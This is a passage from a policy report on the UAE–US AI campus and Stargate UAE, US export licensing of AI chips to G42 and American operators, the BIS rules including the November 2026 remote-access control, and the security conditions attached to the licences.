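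Public evidence of G42's break with China comes largely from G42 itself. Just Security notes that the State Department was still hinting at concerns about technology transfer in 2025, perhaps because of G42's reported ties to Huawei. Members of Congress also repeated intelligence warnings about the UAE's wider relationship with China, and G42 could not settle those concerns by replacing its own equipment.

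### The May 2025 agreement

President Trump and the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, unveiled the campus in Abu Dhabi on 15 May 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a ten-square-mile site with 5 gigawatts of data centres, starting with 1 gigawatt. Nuclear, solar and gas plants would supply the power. G42 would build the campus and operate it with several American companies, and the computing was "reserved for US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers". The UAE promised to prevent diversion, and the two governments agreed to strengthen checks on customers' identities.

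The announcement presented Abu Dhabi as a good place to serve users abroad from, since nearly half the world's population lives within 3,200 kilometres. A signal in optical fibre can travel that distance and back in about 32 milliseconds if the cable runs fairly straight. Someone in Mumbai or Cairo would hardly notice the delay. Distance matters much less when a lab is training a model, because no user is waiting for an answer.

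Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE* reported that the UAE could import 500,000 advanced chips a year under the agreement, with 20% going to G42. That would leave 400,000 a year for American companies. At about 350 chips per megawatt, a year's imports would fill 1.4 gigawatts of data centres. The reported ceiling would therefore have allowed the UAE to equip the whole campus in three and a half years, though construction was always likely to take longer.

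The 80/20 split applies to the chips. G42 builds the campus regardless of who receives them, so its share of the property business is much larger than 20%. American companies would hold most of the machines and decide what ran on them, in buildings owned by an Emirati group.

The agreement did not itself authorise any exports. Two days before the unveiling, the Commerce Department had said it would abandon the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era plan that sorted countries into tiers with different access to chips. But older rules still required American approval for chip sales to the UAE, and the department took months to issue the first licences.

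### Stargate UAE

A week after the unveiling, G42 and its partners announced the campus's first project, Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster for OpenAI to be built in five phases. The National's *Stargate UAE progress* (2025) lists the partners as OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank, with Khazna as the developer. According to the launch announcement, OpenAI and Oracle would operate the cluster. OpenAI backed out of direct contracts at the formerly Stargate-branded sites in Norway and Britain, but Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* still listed OpenAI as the user of the Emirati site in November 2026.

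The partners have not published their contracts. From their announcements and Epoch AI's assessment, the layers appear to divide like this:

| Layer | Company | How firm is this? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Site and buildings | Khazna, part of G42 | Announced, and two buildings finished |
| Chips | Designed by Nvidia, probably owned by G42 | Epoch AI's judgement |
| Network and security equipment | Cisco | Announced |
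| Operation | OpenAI and Oracle | Announced, without a published division of work |
| Tenant | OpenAI | Announced; rent and length of lease not public |
| Investment or other support | SoftBank | Named as a partner, with no clear role |

The most important uncertainty is who owns the chips. Epoch AI thinks it is probably G42, but also notes reports that G42, Oracle or both could buy 100,000 top chips a year. Chips bought by Oracle would presumably count towards the American companies' 80%, while chips bought by G42 would count towards its own much smaller allowance, even if OpenAI used them for the same work.

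The operating arrangement at Stargate UAE is unusual among these providers. G42 owns the building and probably the chips, but the plan leaves operation to OpenAI, the tenant, and Oracle. If the partners keep to that plan, those two companies will have the closest control of the machines, though G42 staff would still run the building's power and cooling. By contrast, Fluidstack's main role at the sites Anthropic is thought to use is to operate them.

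Epoch AI projects that the full gigawatt will cost $37.9 billion and provide as much computing power as about two million H100s, the Nvidia chips that were the industry standard in 2023. The first 200 megawatts account for $7.6 billion of that cost and about 253,000 H100-equivalents. A GB300 does roughly two and a half times as much arithmetic as an H100, so the first phase would need about 100,000 GB300s. The ratio of 350 chips per megawatt gives only 70,000. The two estimates differ mainly because Epoch AI treats the 200 megawatts as power for computing equipment alone.

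### The order of approvals

Microsoft had chips in the UAE before the May 2025 agreement. By its own account, licences from the Biden administration had allowed it to accumulate the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s, a model released in 2020. In September 2025 the Commerce Department approved the equivalent of another 60,400. Microsoft was to receive far fewer chips than that, because they were much newer. A GB300 does about eight times as much arithmetic as an A100, so 60,400 A100s correspond to roughly 7,500 GB300s.

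In October 2025 Bloomberg reported the first licences under the May agreement, which allowed Nvidia to sell to American companies operating in the UAE but not to G42. On 19 November the US Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 GB300s or their equivalent for G42. This was nearly five times the computing power in Microsoft's September approval, but only a third to a half of what the first phase of Stargate UAE would need, and well below the 100,000 chips a year that G42 had wanted.

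| Date | Recipient | Step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before 2025 | Microsoft | Licences for the equivalent of 21,500 A100s |
| September 2025 | Microsoft | Licences for the equivalent of 60,400 more |
| October 2025 | American operators | First reported licences under the May agreement |
| November 2025 | G42 | Licence for up to 35,000 GB300s or their equivalent |
| May 2026 | G42 | First batch of chips reportedly arrives |
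| 10 July 2026 | UAE government, G42, Core42 and eight American companies | No individual licence needed for AI chips |
| 6 April 2027 | G42 and Core42 | Licence-free access due to expire |

Yousef Al Otaiba, the UAE's ambassador in Washington, said the first batch of chips reached the country in May 2026, six months after G42 received its licence, Middle East AI News reports. Nobody has said how many chips were in that batch. The campus buildings were unfinished at the time, so any chips that G42 switched on straight away must have gone somewhere else, perhaps to one of Khazna's older data centres.

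The American government changed the system in July 2026 with a rule in the Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). The rule moves the UAE into Country Group A:5, a favoured group that includes many American allies. It keeps the licence requirement for advanced chips, although some accounts describe the change as an end to restrictions on AI chips for the UAE. It exempts UAE government agencies, G42, Core42 and eight American companies with their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. The exemption applies only if the final recipient and every end user are on this list.

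The list does not include Anthropic, or Khazna under its own name. Khazna's absence may not matter if it only provides buildings and another G42 company receives the chips. MGX is also absent, but the Commerce Department intends to look favourably on licence applications involving it. The exemption does not cover Emirati state-owned corporations in general, so G42 and Core42 needed their own entries.

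G42 and Core42 will lose their status on 6 April 2027, 270 days after the rule took effect, unless they become American companies or the department approves them again. The eight American companies face no such deadline. The law firm Morgan Lewis points out in *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) that the rule never defines "become US companies". It is unclear whether G42 would qualify by moving its headquarters, creating an American parent company or selling most of its shares to Americans.

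Emirati officials have reportedly promised that Americans will own most of G42, according to Just Security. In July, the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan summarized a Wall Street Journal report that G42 was considering selling shares to American investors (*«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين*, 2026). By September, the company was in exploratory talks to raise billions of dollars, according to Al Bayan's *«جي 42» تدرس جمع مليارات الدولارات* (2026), which cited Bloomberg. The talks were still exploratory seven months before the deadline, which leaves little time to transfer a majority of a company this size.

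If G42 becomes American to keep buying chips, the UAE's national AI champion will fail the ownership test of sovereignty. If it does not, Stargate UAE could probably continue with Oracle or OpenAI receiving new chips, provided G42 does not count as an end user. G42 would then hold less of the project, much as Fluidstack does at its American sites.

### Why did American operators get chips first?

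The May agreement already favoured American companies, by reserving computing for hyperscalers and approved cloud providers and reportedly giving American companies four-fifths of the chips. Licensing those companies first was the easiest way to begin. They are also subject to American law wherever they operate. If Microsoft broke a licence condition in Abu Dhabi, American officials could pursue the parent company in the United States, where most of its business and property is. Apart from future chip supplies, they would have less to seize or restrict if G42 broke one.

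Distrust of G42 also played a part. Freifeld (2026) reports in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* that licences for companies like G42 were contentious partly because those companies might serve Chinese customers. An American operator could also have Chinese customers, but the US government could more easily demand their names and order the operator to stop serving them.

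The delay also gave Washington bargaining power. The Commerce Department reportedly approved sales only after pressing the UAE to carry out its promises to invest in the United States, according to Just Security. When it received its licence, G42 (2025) promised to match in the United States whatever it built in the UAE. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) again tied licence-free access to matching investment. Investment seems to have been a condition of approval. Concern about China may explain why some officials wanted to hold G42 back, but it does not explain the demand for investment in American data centres.

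Critics suspect that the approvals were also influenced by Sheikh Tahnoon's purchase of a 49% stake in World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company founded by the families of President Trump and his Middle East envoy, Steve Witkoff. Senator Elizabeth Warren cited the purchase when she attacked the July 2026 rule. The purchase preceded the approvals, but that alone does not show that it caused them, and G42 still waited longer than the American operators. The purchase is more relevant to why G42 received broad access at all than to why it received access after those operators.

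American operators were reported to have received the first licences under the agreement about six weeks before G42 was, and since July 2026 all of them have been on the same exemption list. A former Commerce Department official told Freifeld that the rule had ended the debate within the administration over individual licences. Combs (2026) reports in *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* that Talal Al Kaissi, chief executive of Core42, one of the two Emirati beneficiaries, maintains that the change will strengthen AI security and has called some commentary on it inaccurate.

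### What has G42 built so far?

Workers began clearing land for the first two buildings in June 2025. By December more than 5,000 people were on site, and Mubadala's chief executive, Khaldoon Al Mubarak, promised that the first 200 megawatts would be ready in the third quarter of 2026, according to The National's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025). The target later slipped to the end of 2026, according to TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026).

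On 8 December 2026 Khazna announced that both buildings were finished. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that the facility was only then entering commissioning, when engineers test the power, cooling and backup systems and prepare the machines for customers. Epoch AI had put running capacity at zero on 18 November and projected 200 megawatts for December. But its most recent satellite image was a year old, so this estimate is weaker evidence than Khazna's statement that commissioning had just begun.

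Eighteen months from land clearing to finished buildings is quick, especially during a war. Before the war with Iran, 100-megawatt data centres in the UAE took about 22 months on average to connect, according to a model that Just Security cites. Khazna would match that average if commissioning took another four months. *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reports that Khazna was also about to deliver a separate 100-megawatt data centre in Ajman, north-east of Dubai. Khazna first announced that project in October 2024, and it was more than a year late, according to Epoch AI.

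The other 800 megawatts of Stargate UAE will come later. In October 2025 G42 expected to finish the whole gigawatt in three years, and Epoch AI's median estimate is January 2028. But Khazna was only mobilising for the next phase in December 2026. If the next buildings also take 18 months, they will be ready in mid-2028. On that schedule, Epoch AI's date looks too early, and Khazna would need to build all four remaining phases at roughly the same time to meet G42's date.

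Plans for the remaining 4,000 megawatts of the campus are even less certain. The UAE has been revising the design after Iranian attacks, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). On the latest public evidence, G42 has announced 5,000 megawatts, assigned 1,000 to OpenAI's project and built 200, none of which is confirmed to be in service.

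### Microsoft's capacity and Core42's sites abroad

In November 2025 Microsoft said it was already using its chips in the UAE to offer models from OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as its own and open-source models. Customers reach these models through Microsoft's cloud, and the service does not depend on Stargate UAE opening. Anthropic's models can run in the country without Anthropic appearing on the July exemption list, because Microsoft receives the chips.

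Microsoft plans to spend $15.2 billion in the UAE between 2023 and 2029, including its investment in G42. In November 2025, it announced that Khazna would supply it with another 200 megawatts of capacity, due to start opening before the end of 2026. This is separate from the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE, which are for OpenAI. Microsoft may use some of Khazna's Ajman site, but neither company has publicly confirmed that.

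In December 2024, Core42 also leased more than 70 megawatts of capacity in the United States, at TeraWulf's Lake Mariner site in New York, where Fluidstack is also a tenant. TeraWulf began earning rent from Core42 in 2025, so Core42 had active capacity in New York before Stargate UAE had finished a building. Chips that stay in the United States need no export licence, which made it easier to expand there while G42 was waiting for approval to send chips to Abu Dhabi.

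G42 has also paid for supercomputers in California and Texas that use very large chips from the American company Cerebras instead of Nvidia's. Core42 has announced a cluster of AMD chips in Grenoble, France, with the data-centre company DataOne, and Khazna is developing a site in Egypt. No frontier lab is publicly known to be a tenant of any of these projects.

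## When do a provider's chips need an American export licence?

A sufficiently powerful AI chip needs an American export licence in any of three cases: it is going to a country on an American list; the company receiving it has its ultimate parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo; or, since 19 November 2026, a data centre abroad will use it to supply a large amount of computing over a network to a company with such a parent. Nscale's European chips for Microsoft fit none of these cases, so they need no licence. G42's chips in Abu Dhabi would need one, but G42 is exempt until April 2027.

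The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, issues and enforces the US export rules. They cover exports from the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another, and "in-country transfers", in which an item gets a new user or use within the same foreign country. A British company with chips in Norway may therefore need American permission to change tenants. The rules do not affect Nscale's sites in Texas and West Virginia, or any of the sites Fluidstack is thought to be fitting out for Anthropic, because those chips stay in the United States.

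### Is the chip powerful enough?

BIS scores a chip by its "total processing performance", or TPP. This is the number of operations the chip can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 does about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. If a chip can work with numbers of several lengths, its highest score counts.

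A second measure, performance density, is the TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Morgan Lewis' *Navigating the New Export Maze* (2024) explains that only silicon made with newer, non-planar transistors counts towards the area. The H100 measures 814 square millimetres, which gives it a density of about 19. Without a density limit, a buyer could get around the TPP limit by combining many small, efficient chips that each scored just below it.

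A data-centre chip falls under the controls if it meets any row of this table:

| Category in the rules | TPP | Performance density |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Higher (3A090.a) | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Higher (3A090.a) | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Lower (3A090.b) | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| Lower (3A090.b) | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

Chips neither designed nor marketed for data centres, such as those in games consoles, are exempt from the licence requirement unless their total processing performance (TPP) reaches 4,800. Servers that contain controlled chips need the same licences as the chips.

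The thresholds date from October 2023, when BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised the first controls, released a year earlier. The 2022 controls also depended on how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia responded by selling Chinese customers versions with slower connections, and BIS then dropped that criterion.

Nvidia's A100 scores 4,992, just above the threshold for export controls, and a GB300 scores about 60,000. Every cluster that Nscale, Fluidstack or G42 is building for a frontier lab therefore uses controlled chips. Whether those chips need a licence depends on the country and the companies involved.

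### Which country is the chip going to?

The 2022 controls were aimed mainly at China. In October 2023 BIS extended them to three lists of countries (BIS, *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization*, 2024). Country Group D:1 covers countries that raise national-security concerns, D:4 those that raise missile-technology concerns, and D:5 those under arms embargoes. Saudi Arabia and the UAE came under the controls because both were in D:4. A country on one of these lists is exempt if it also belongs to the favoured groups A:5 or A:6. Norway, Britain, Portugal and Iceland are in A:5 and on none of the D lists.

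The lists change, and Cambodia left D:5, the group of arms-embargoed countries, in February 2026, according to Mondaq's *Bureau of Industry and Security Issues Final Rule Removing Cambodia* (2026). Cambodian companies therefore no longer count as coming from an arms-embargoed country.

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration tried to replace this patchwork with a worldwide system. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, gave 18 allies the easiest access to chips, set limits for most other countries, and introduced a control on the weights of some advanced AI models. Norway and Britain were among the 18, but Portugal and Iceland were not. If BIS had enforced the rule, Nscale could have faced limits at Sines and Keflavik that it did not face at Narvik.

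Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the rule, according to Faegre Drinker (2025). On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would issue a replacement. The rule then remained in the regulations, unenforced, for 18 months. In practice BIS required licences for the D groups, as before, and for companies with Chinese parents.

In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, concluded that the announcement was itself a "rule", so it could not formally take effect until the administration submitted it to Congress. *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026) suggests the practical effect would be small, because the office cannot make BIS enforce anything. According to Morgan Lewis, the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress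 in July that the administration no longer planned a replacement and would work on other rules instead.

The most important of those other rules, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. It is an "interim final rule", which applies immediately while the public can still comment, in this case until 19 January 2027. It formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule and, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), also removes the control on model weights. The licence requirement for the D groups is back in the regulations themselves, so it no longer depends on a statement about which parts of a larger rule BIS would enforce.

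The November rule also adds a licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion "higher-than-normal". The Commerce Secretary can add any other country to the list after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser, so a European host country could in principle be added without a vote in Congress.

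In those five countries, chips going to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States need no licence, provided that whoever exports, reexports or transfers them reports the transaction to BIS. BIS has published filing instructions and warned that they may change. The exemption gives American clouds a commercial advantage. Microsoft could equip its own data centre in Malaysia if its supplier filed the reports, while Nscale would need a licence to equip an identical one for itself.

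In the UAE, chips still need a licence unless everyone who receives or uses them is on the July 2026 exemption list. A company can apply to BIS to join the list. The July rule in the Federal Register gives the Commerce Secretary 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the national security adviser. BIS then has five days to tell the applicant. Nscale could apply if it wanted to build in Abu Dhabi, and so could Anthropic.

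### Where does the ultimate parent have its headquarters?

Since 17 November 2023, BIS has required a licence for chips going to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever the chips will be. For export purposes, the United States treats Hong Kong as part of China. The rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from getting around country-based restrictions by buying chips through subsidiaries elsewhere. For example, a Chinese company's Norwegian subsidiary needs a licence for chips that a Norwegian-owned company in Norway can buy without one.

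The AI Diffusion Rule moved this requirement, for the more powerful chips, into the same section as the new worldwide controls. When BIS announced that it would not enforce the new controls, some exporters wondered whether the older requirement had lapsed too. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), released on 31 May, confirmed that it still applied. CM Trade Law (2026) advises exporters to trace who ultimately owns each customer, because an address in Oslo or Kuala Lumpur does not alone determine whether the requirement applies.

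The guidance did not require "bona fide operators of data centers" to stop using or servicing chips they already had. It did not define "bona fide", and the permission lasts only "until further notice".

A Chinese-owned company abroad is also unlikely to get the licence. A January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026) sets a "presumption of denial" for such buyers, meaning that BIS will refuse unless the applicant gives it a strong reason not to. The same rule relaxed the policy for some direct sales to China. According to BIS, it allows case-by-case review of chips that score below 21,000, such as Nvidia's H200, if they ship from the United States and meet certain conditions. A Chinese company may therefore have a better chance of getting H200s approved for Shanghai than for its subsidiary's data centre in Norway.

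The ultimate parents of Nscale, Fluidstack and G42 are all outside the D:5 countries, so the headquarters requirement does not restrict what these providers buy, and it did not originally restrict whom they served.

### Who will use the chips remotely?

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy controlled chips abroad could still rent them. BIS concluded in 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not an export, and reaffirmed that view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Export law covered hardware, software and technology, whereas a cloud customer received the results of calculations but no hardware.

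Under the November rule, a company needs a licence to export, reexport or transfer controlled chips if it knows that they will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing to companies with a parent in a D:5 country or Macau. In export law, knowing includes being aware of a high probability that this will happen, so a supplier cannot protect itself by avoiding obvious questions. The rule still does not treat renting out computing as an export.

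"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total, which is about 760 H100s or 200 GB300s by the scores above. Two hundred GB300s fit in three racks and need roughly 0.6 megawatts, about 1% of the capacity that Nscale had running in August 2026. Providers can still rent a few dozen chips to a Chinese start-up without a licence, but almost any cluster large enough to announce publicly would exceed the limit.

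Several features make the control hard to avoid:

- The limit applies to a single data centre or to "linked data centers", which are sites networked to share work and resources as one system. Splitting a Chinese customer's cluster between two linked buildings does not help.
- It applies to later changes of use. If a provider imports chips for an American tenant and then gives a Chinese tenant access above the limit, the provider needs a licence for the change, even if it was not a party to the original export.
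- There is no minimum share of American content. Export law normally ignores small American components in a foreign-made product, but a controlled chip counts here whatever server surrounds it.

The rule makes an exception for commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or videos to show someone, because BIS considers them less of a threat to national security. Two identical clusters rented to the same Chinese company can therefore have different legal status depending on what the company runs on them. A provider relying on the exception would need a way to know that the customer was using the chips to rank videos and not to train a chatbot.

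The new restrictions on AI chips depend on where the customer's parent company is, and the data centre can be in Norway, Malaysia or any other foreign country. The rule's summary refers to "overseas data centers", so a Chinese company can apparently still rent the same chips in Texas. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) wrongly describes the restrictions as applying to data centres in arms-embargoed countries.

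### What happens to existing customers and contracts?

Data centres that were already providing significant computing to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Morrison Foerster reports that those that continue without one will "face future export restrictions". These would make it hard for a provider to buy the next generation of chips, which could be worse than losing one customer. Shipments already on their way on 19 November have a separate 30-day grace period, subject to conditions.

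Neither provision protects a contract just because the parties signed it before the rule came out. If the chips had not left the supplier and the service had not begun, the exporter needs a licence before shipping them for a use the rule covers. This matters for companies like Nscale, which sign contracts years before they install the chips, although Nscale's largest customers are American and fall outside the restriction.

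The status of older arrangements is less clear. Morrison Foerster says the rule contains "contestable assertions" about earlier data centres that Chinese companies used remotely. The headquarters requirement covers chips that are "for" a Chinese company, and BIS might argue that this includes a cluster bought to fill one Chinese customer's order. A provider could answer that BIS had said since 2009 that remote computing was not an export. Until BIS or a court settles the point, a provider that followed the old opinions cannot be certain that it complied with the licence requirement.

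### One cluster in three countries

Suppose a British provider buys 30,000 GB300s, which would need a data centre of nearly 90 megawatts, and rents them all to Microsoft. When Microsoft leaves, a Chinese AI company takes over the whole cluster. It plans to train language models, so the recommender exception does not apply. The cluster's total score is about 1.8 billion TPP, 150 times the limit for remote use. The provider owns the chips throughout. These are the results under the rules in force since 19 November:

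| Site | Tenant | Licence needed? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Norway | Microsoft | No | Norway is not a listed country, and neither company has a parent in a D:5 country |
| Norway | Chinese company | Yes | Remote use is far above the limit |
| UAE | Microsoft | Yes | The provider is not on the UAE exemption list |
| UAE | Chinese company | Yes | The provider is not on the list, and remote use is above the limit |
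| Malaysia | Microsoft | Probably not | The exclusion for American companies should apply, if the exporter files a report |
| Malaysia | Chinese company | Yes | The exclusion no longer applies, and remote use is above the limit |

The answer for Malaysia is uncertain because Microsoft may not count as the chips' end user. According to Morrison Foerster, the exclusion covers American "ultimate consignees or end users". The provider is the consignee because it receives the chips, so Microsoft has to qualify as the end user. Export regulations define an end user as the person abroad who receives and ultimately uses an item, which fits a company with its own servers better than one that logs in to somebody else's. Microsoft could remove the doubt by buying the chips itself and paying the provider only to house and run them.

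Ownership also changes the result in the UAE. If Microsoft or Core42 bought the chips, the first Emirati case would need no licence, but the Chinese case would still need one. According to the July rule, being on the exemption list does not override controls based on how an item will be used, and the new remote-use control is one of those. G42 can therefore import chips without a licence for now, but would need one to rent a large cluster to a Chinese company.

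On 18 November, the day before the rule took effect, only the two Emirati cases would have needed a licence. Malaysia was not a listed country, and having a remote tenant did not trigger the licence requirement. The biggest change is in Norway, where BIS now has a say in a transaction between a British landlord and a Chinese tenant for the use of machines that may have been in the country for years.

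The history of the Norwegian case comes down to the difference between buying and renting:

| Period | A Chinese company buys chips for Norway | A Chinese company rents a British provider's chips there |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before 17 November 2023 | No licence | No licence |
| 17 November 2023 to 18 November 2026 | Licence needed | No licence, on BIS's published opinions |
| Since 19 November 2026 | Licence needed | Licence needed above 12,000,000 TPP |

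### Nscale and ByteDance

In April 2025, Nscale was discussing a deal to rent Nvidia GB200 chips at its sites in Norway to the Chinese company ByteDance, according to GuruFocus' *Startup Nscale Aims for $2.7 Billion AI Play*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. Nscale was trying to raise about $2.7 billion, and its offering documents mentioned the expected contract, worth $2 billion. ByteDance confirmed the talks but indicated that the reported size might be overstated.

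The figure is also somewhat suspect because Nscale was using the expected contract to attract lenders. It offered customer contracts, chips and data-centre leases as security for the loans. It had about 40 megawatts in operation at the time, in Norway and Texas, so a $2 billion customer would have made it look much larger.

Nscale's later filings imply a contract value of $128,000 to $230,000 per chip, so $2 billion would pay for roughly 9,000 to 16,000 chips. Under the rules of April 2025, Nscale could apparently have gone ahead without a licence. The chips were controlled, but Norway was not a listed country, Nscale was British, and ByteDance would only have used the chips remotely. If ByteDance had bought the same chips and installed them in the same building, the exporter would have needed a licence.

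There is no public sign that the two companies signed the contract. Three months later Nscale announced its Narvik project with OpenAI, not ByteDance, as the customer. Public accounts of Nscale's filings do not name ByteDance as a customer either. But by those accounts, about $15 billion of the September order book is outside the Microsoft and Anthropic contracts, which is enough to include a deal of this size, so the companies may have signed without announcing it. My guess is that the talks lapsed, because Nscale soon found much larger American customers, and a big Chinese customer would have been awkward for a company that depends on Nvidia and was preparing to sell shares in New York.

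Today, whether Nscale would need a licence would depend on ByteDance's purpose. About 300 GB200s reach the new limit, so even a deal a tenth of the reported size would exceed it. Nscale would need a licence if ByteDance wanted to train AI models. If ByteDance used the cluster only to choose videos for TikTok users, the recommender exception could apply, and Nscale might not need a licence.

### Should export rules cover remote use?

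The case for the rule is that owning the chips matters little in AI. A company that trains a model on rented chips gets the same model as one that owns them, and it can copy the finished weights home. If the controls are meant to limit the computing available to Chinese AI developers, they achieve little by stopping those developers from buying 30,000 chips for Norway while letting them rent 30,000 there. BIS (2026) makes this argument when it describes the rule as preventing companies from circumventing existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. Unusually, it adds that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote and directed the rule.

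The argument is stronger if a lack of computing power is what holds Chinese developers back. Feith (2026) told a Senate committee in June that China has strong engineers, plentiful energy and capable AI companies, but that computing power is likely to decide the competition. He said China's best AI chips are much less capable than America's and are falling further behind, partly because of export controls. If he is right, foreign data centres are an obvious way for Chinese companies to make up the difference, and losing access to them would hurt those companies. They could still train models with domestic chips, but they would need more chips and more electricity.

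One objection is that the limit is too low for the purpose BIS gives, which is to stop companies from training advanced models. A cluster of 200 GB300s would take roughly three years to train a model on the scale of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, assuming typical efficiency and Epoch AI's estimate of the computing that model needed. A limit ten times higher would still catch every cluster that could train a frontier model in a reasonable time. A low limit does make it harder to spread work across many unconnected sites, and I find that a better justification for the number than preventing training. Spreading work this way is useful for running finished models and for experiments, though it is a poor way to train a single large model.

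Providers also complain that they must investigate who directly and indirectly owns their customers, and that they are responsible for changes long after the chips arrive. Companies with several sites have to decide whether those sites are "linked", and perhaps separate the computing they sell to Chinese customers from the rest. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies comment on both the limit and the method of adding sites together, so BIS may yet revise them.

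The older objection to wide controls is that they help foreign competitors. ITIF (2025), an American technology-policy think tank, argued that sudden policy changes push international customers towards Chinese suppliers, and noted that China had created a $47.5 billion fund for its chip industry the previous year. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* made a similar case against a separate proposal, discussed below. Neither addressed the November rule, but the concern applies most easily to the five newly listed countries. A Malaysian cloud company waiting for an American licence, for example, has a reason to consider Huawei's chips.

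The concern is weaker for Nscale in Europe. Its main customers want Nvidia chips, and it needs no licence to serve them from Norway or Portugal. The rule stops it from renting large clusters to Chinese companies, which might have mattered if it were short of tenants. The larger issue for European governments is probably the precedent that Washington can now restrict whom a European company serves from a data centre in Europe. Under the rule, countries that "tolerate evasion" could also face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in US export rules.

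### Bills in Congress

Li (2026) reports in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* that the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by a large majority in mid-January 2026. There is no public sign that the Senate has voted on it. The November rule relies on the existing export-control law of 2018, under which BIS has to attach its restriction to the export or transfer of a chip. The bill would bring remote use directly under export-control law, so BIS could regulate access itself. That would give it a firmer legal basis for dealing with data centres whose chips arrived years ago.

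Congress has also used the annual defence bill to propose chip controls. The Senate's 2025 version contained the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers offer their products to American buyers before selling to countries of concern. The Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade body, objected in a letter that the amendment would cover gaming chips and extend restrictions to more than 140 additional countries (SIA, 2025). Congress dropped the measure from the final bill that December. According to The Washington Sun, as of 3 December 2026 lawmakers were considering stricter chip controls for the new defence bill and seeking President Trump's approval.

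A separate proposal, the Chip Security Act, would require security mechanisms on chips, mainly so that American officials could check where they were. SIA (2026) opposes it, arguing that the technology is untested and could damage trust in American chips. Under the bill, Washington could remotely verify where a provider in Norway or Abu Dhabi keeps its machines instead of relying on the provider's promise.

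## What security conditions come with the licences, and who checks them?

American licences for AI chips in the UAE carry security conditions, but the US government has not published them. Most of the known details come from Microsoft and G42, which have to meet them. Chips that G42 has imported without a licence since July 2026 carry no licence conditions, and Nscale's European sites have never needed such a licence.

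### What is public about the licences?

The US Commerce Department described the conditions on G42's November 2025 licence in two sentences. It called them "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and said that its Bureau of Industry and Security "is engaging with the companies regarding these requirements" and would monitor compliance. The present tense suggests that some details were still open when the department announced the approval.

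Microsoft describes the conditions on its own licences only in general terms. It says those granted under the Biden administration required "strong cybersecurity, national security, and other technology conditions", and those granted in September 2025 were based on "updated and stringent technology safeguards". The terms therefore changed between administrations, but Microsoft does not say how, or whether the new ones are harder to meet.

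### The assurance agreement

When Microsoft invested in G42 in April 2024, the two companies signed an "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement". It is a contract between the companies, despite its name, and in it each gives security assurances to its home government. Microsoft (2024) called it binding and the first of its kind. It covers cybersecurity, physical security, export controls, data protection, responsible AI and checks on customers' identities.

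The text of Microsoft's agreement with G42 is not public, but Microsoft executives described parts of it to Reuters (*Microsoft’s UAE deal could transfer key US chips, AI tech abroad*, republished by Free Malaysia Today, 2024). G42 must find out who is using Microsoft's technology and must not let Chinese companies train AI models with it. If G42 breaks the agreement, Microsoft can impose financial penalties and enforce them through arbitration in London, without having to rely on Emirati courts. It could also pursue G42's assets in many countries.

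Those penalties are the most concrete sanction anyone has described, but Microsoft's ties to G42 give it reasons not to use them. Microsoft owns part of G42, Microsoft's president sits on G42's board, and G42's subsidiary Khazna supplies Microsoft with data centres. But Microsoft also needs the US government's trust to get its own licences, and ignoring a breach could hurt it far more than a quarrel with G42.

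The agreement's customer checks, as the executives described them, apply to Microsoft's technology, which may not include Nvidia chips that G42 buys for OpenAI to use. But the agreement is a contract and does not depend on an export licence, so it presumably still binds G42 after the July 2026 exemption.

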